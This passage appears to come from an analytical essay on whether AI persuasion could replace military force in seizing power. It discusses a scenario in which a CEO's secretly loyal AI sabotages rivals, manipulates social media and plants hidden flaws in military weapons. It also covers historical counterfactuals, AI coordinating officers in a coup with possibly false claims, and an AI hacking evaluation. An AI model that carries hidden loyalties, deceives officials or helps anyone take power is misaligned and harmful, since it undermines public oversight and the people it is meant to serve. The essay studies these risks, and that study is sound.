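Alex Kastner extends the argument to a complete seizure of power in the AI Futures Project scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The CEO of the leading AI company secretly trains its models to be loyal to him, and they pass that loyalty on to their successors. The models help persuade the government to shut down rival projects. By 2028 nearly every ambitious person relies on the AI for advice, but it gives the CEO and his allies better advice and quietly sabotages his rivals.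 It also tilts social media in his favor. A politician close to him wins the presidency, and the CEO gradually becomes the real ruler. The AI has planted hidden flaws in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons that would make a coup possible, but he never needs to use them.

An earlier version of the scenario ended in a military coup. Kastner replaced it because an AI able to disempower the military could probably do something less heavy-handed. Nobody in the government knows about the hidden flaws, so nobody gives in out of fear of them, and they don't count as coercive backing. This makes the scenario a fair example of persuasion replacing force, although the CEO could fall back on force if persuasion failed.

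This scenario requires that one company has a commanding lead, that its AI systems have the goals their developers give them, that nobody else can check what those goals are, and that the CEO is prominent before he starts. Members of the project put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. A foreign government would have a harder time, because it would first have to get another country's leaders to rely on an AI it controlled.

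In the discussion under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader points out that research has shown AI can nudge large groups, but not that it can get chosen individuals to do particular things. Another doubts that anyone could greatly shift the balance of power without the losers noticing. The second reader agrees that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed, but no experiment has yet found such skill.

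### The case for cost-lowering

A better argument may not help if the listener is loyal or afraid. *‘Are you crazy?’ ‘A little…’* (Goodman, 2025) describes how an American agent, Edwin Lopez, spent 16 months trying to persuade the pilot of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to fly Maduro into American custody. Lopez promised the pilot riches and sent him a link to the $50 million reward for Maduro's capture. They texted about a dozen times. The pilot replied that Venezuelans were anything but traitors, and blocked Lopez's number. American troops seized Maduro in Caracas in January 2026.

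An AI system could have written better messages and sent them to every pilot and bodyguard Maduro had. But Maduro jailed even powerful allies he suspected of disloyalty, so the pilot would have faced the same risk.

Writing to everyone also makes secrecy harder. Suppose each officer a foreign power approaches has a 5 percent chance of reporting the contact. The chance that nobody reports it is about 36 percent with 20 officers and below 1 percent with 100. Maschmeyer notes that a government that discovers subversion can usually stop it. An AI adviser already inside the government would avoid this problem for a while, because it would not need to approach anyone. But if officials found out whom it served, they would have reason to doubt everything it had told them.

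Exposure can also make a government more determined. Quisling's bid for power probably had this effect in Norway. After the pilot refused, Lopez's allies published a photograph from the pilot's meeting with the agent to make Maduro distrust him, but within a week the pilot was on television as an example of loyalty.

The defenders would have AI too. A cabinet could ask systems from several companies to check a claim about an army or a general. The forum post gives three reasons to doubt this check: the systems might collude, lack access to the relevant files, or disagree so often that officials just pick a favorite. Still, an attacker would have to compromise or out-argue every system, because a convincing alarm from any one of them would be enough for the defenders.

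AI advice might even make threats less effective. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent, and the other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. The result is only suggestive, because these were older models playing the leaders of two superpowers in a game that one side had to win. An AI adviser to a small state facing a much stronger one might well recommend giving in.

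Finally, armed opponents can overrule a public that AI has persuaded. The Hungarian communists took power despite a poor election result because the Red Army was in the country. Using AI to make a rival movement twice as popular would not have removed that army.

### Tabriz in 1946 and Helsinki in 1939, with AI

These two counterfactuals are speculation. They assume that one side in each case had an AI system as persuasive as today's best, and that people in the 1940s could receive its messages.

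In December 1946 Pishevari's government in Tabriz needed Tehran to believe that the Red Army might return. Suppose Tehran put the chance of a return at 0.1 and its own chance of winning a war with the Soviet Union at 0.1. Suppose also that it valued the damage from such a war, and the loss from leaving the province alone, at 0.3 each, as shares of what was at stake. Tehran would then have held back only if it had put the chance of the Red Army returning above 0.25.

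AI-made photographs and radio intercepts of Soviet columns might have pushed Tehran's estimate past 0.25 for a few days. But American consular officers could drive around and look for the columns, and Washington was encouraging Iran to advance. AI might also have persuaded some government soldiers to desert or some of the defenders to fight longer, but it could not have supplied shells for the defenders' four cannon. The most useful person to persuade was Stalin. If AI had convinced him in March 1946 that he would never get his oil, he might have kept his troops in Iran, and persuasion would then have saved the government in Tabriz by securing an army to protect it.

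AI persuasion would have had a smaller role in Helsinki in December 1939, because the Red Army was already attacking. With the earlier numbers for that month, giving in made sense only if L, the loss from giving in, was below 0.9, and L was 1 because of Kuusinen's government. If ministers had put their chance of success at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the limit would have risen to 1.1, and giving in would have made sense. Forged reports of mutinies at the front might have lowered their estimate that far, but the ministers could check such reports with Mannerheim, the commander-in-chief.

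Ordinary Finns would have been harder to win over than the arithmetic suggests. Molotov's denial that Soviet planes had bombed Helsinki did not convince people whose homes had burned, and a more fluent denial would hardly have been more convincing. To take power without the Red Army, Kuusinen would have needed a Finnish government that preferred his rule to independence.

Moscow could have used AI more effectively in October, mostly by telling the truth. In the earlier example, the Finns put the chance of attack, q, at only 0.2, but the October terms were worth accepting once q passed one third. Good evidence that Stalin meant to invade might have gotten him the base at Hanko without a war.

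In both cases, AI seems most useful in combination with an army, partly because both cases begin at the moment of crisis. An AI adviser that had spent years beforehand in the Iranian or Finnish prime minister's office could have changed who was in the cabinet and what its members believed about neighboring countries. The outcome would then be much harder to guess.

### When the target's own soldiers change sides

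If AI persuaded a country's officers to arrest their own government, the takeover would still depend on force, though the country's own officers would use it instead of a foreign army. The ministers would lose power, as Mosaddegh did in Iran in 1953, because armed men came for them.

This would still be an important change, because the attacker would not have to pay for an army. A small state, or even a company, could attempt a takeover that once required several divisions. But its hold on the country would be weak. Officers who have changed sides once can do it again, with no foreign garrison to stop them. Leaders installed by American covert operations often lost power later.

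AI might be better than human plotters at getting officers to act together. An officer is more likely to stand aside if he expects the others to, and a system in touch with all of them could tell each one, truthfully or not, what the rest intend. Kastner thinks an AI with only the political skill of the best humans might succeed if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all.

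Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people that someone seizing power has to persuade. In Kastner's scenario, whoever controls the hidden flaws in the Pentagon's weapons has military force without having to win over soldiers. Using those weapons to take power would still be a takeover by force, even if the flaws got there through persuasion.

### Could AI supply the threat itself?

A state without an army might also use AI to threaten damage directly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled by the institute, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start,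 so the result does not show that AI could shut down a defended country. An attacker who reveals enough to be believed may also help the target repair the weakness. Even a successful cyberattack would leave the government in place. In the yielding condition, that is like setting w to 1, so giving in makes sense only if L < qC. With damage of 0.3 and a certain attack, a government might drop a minister or a trade policy. It would hand over the country only if it expected the damage to be about as bad as losing its independence.
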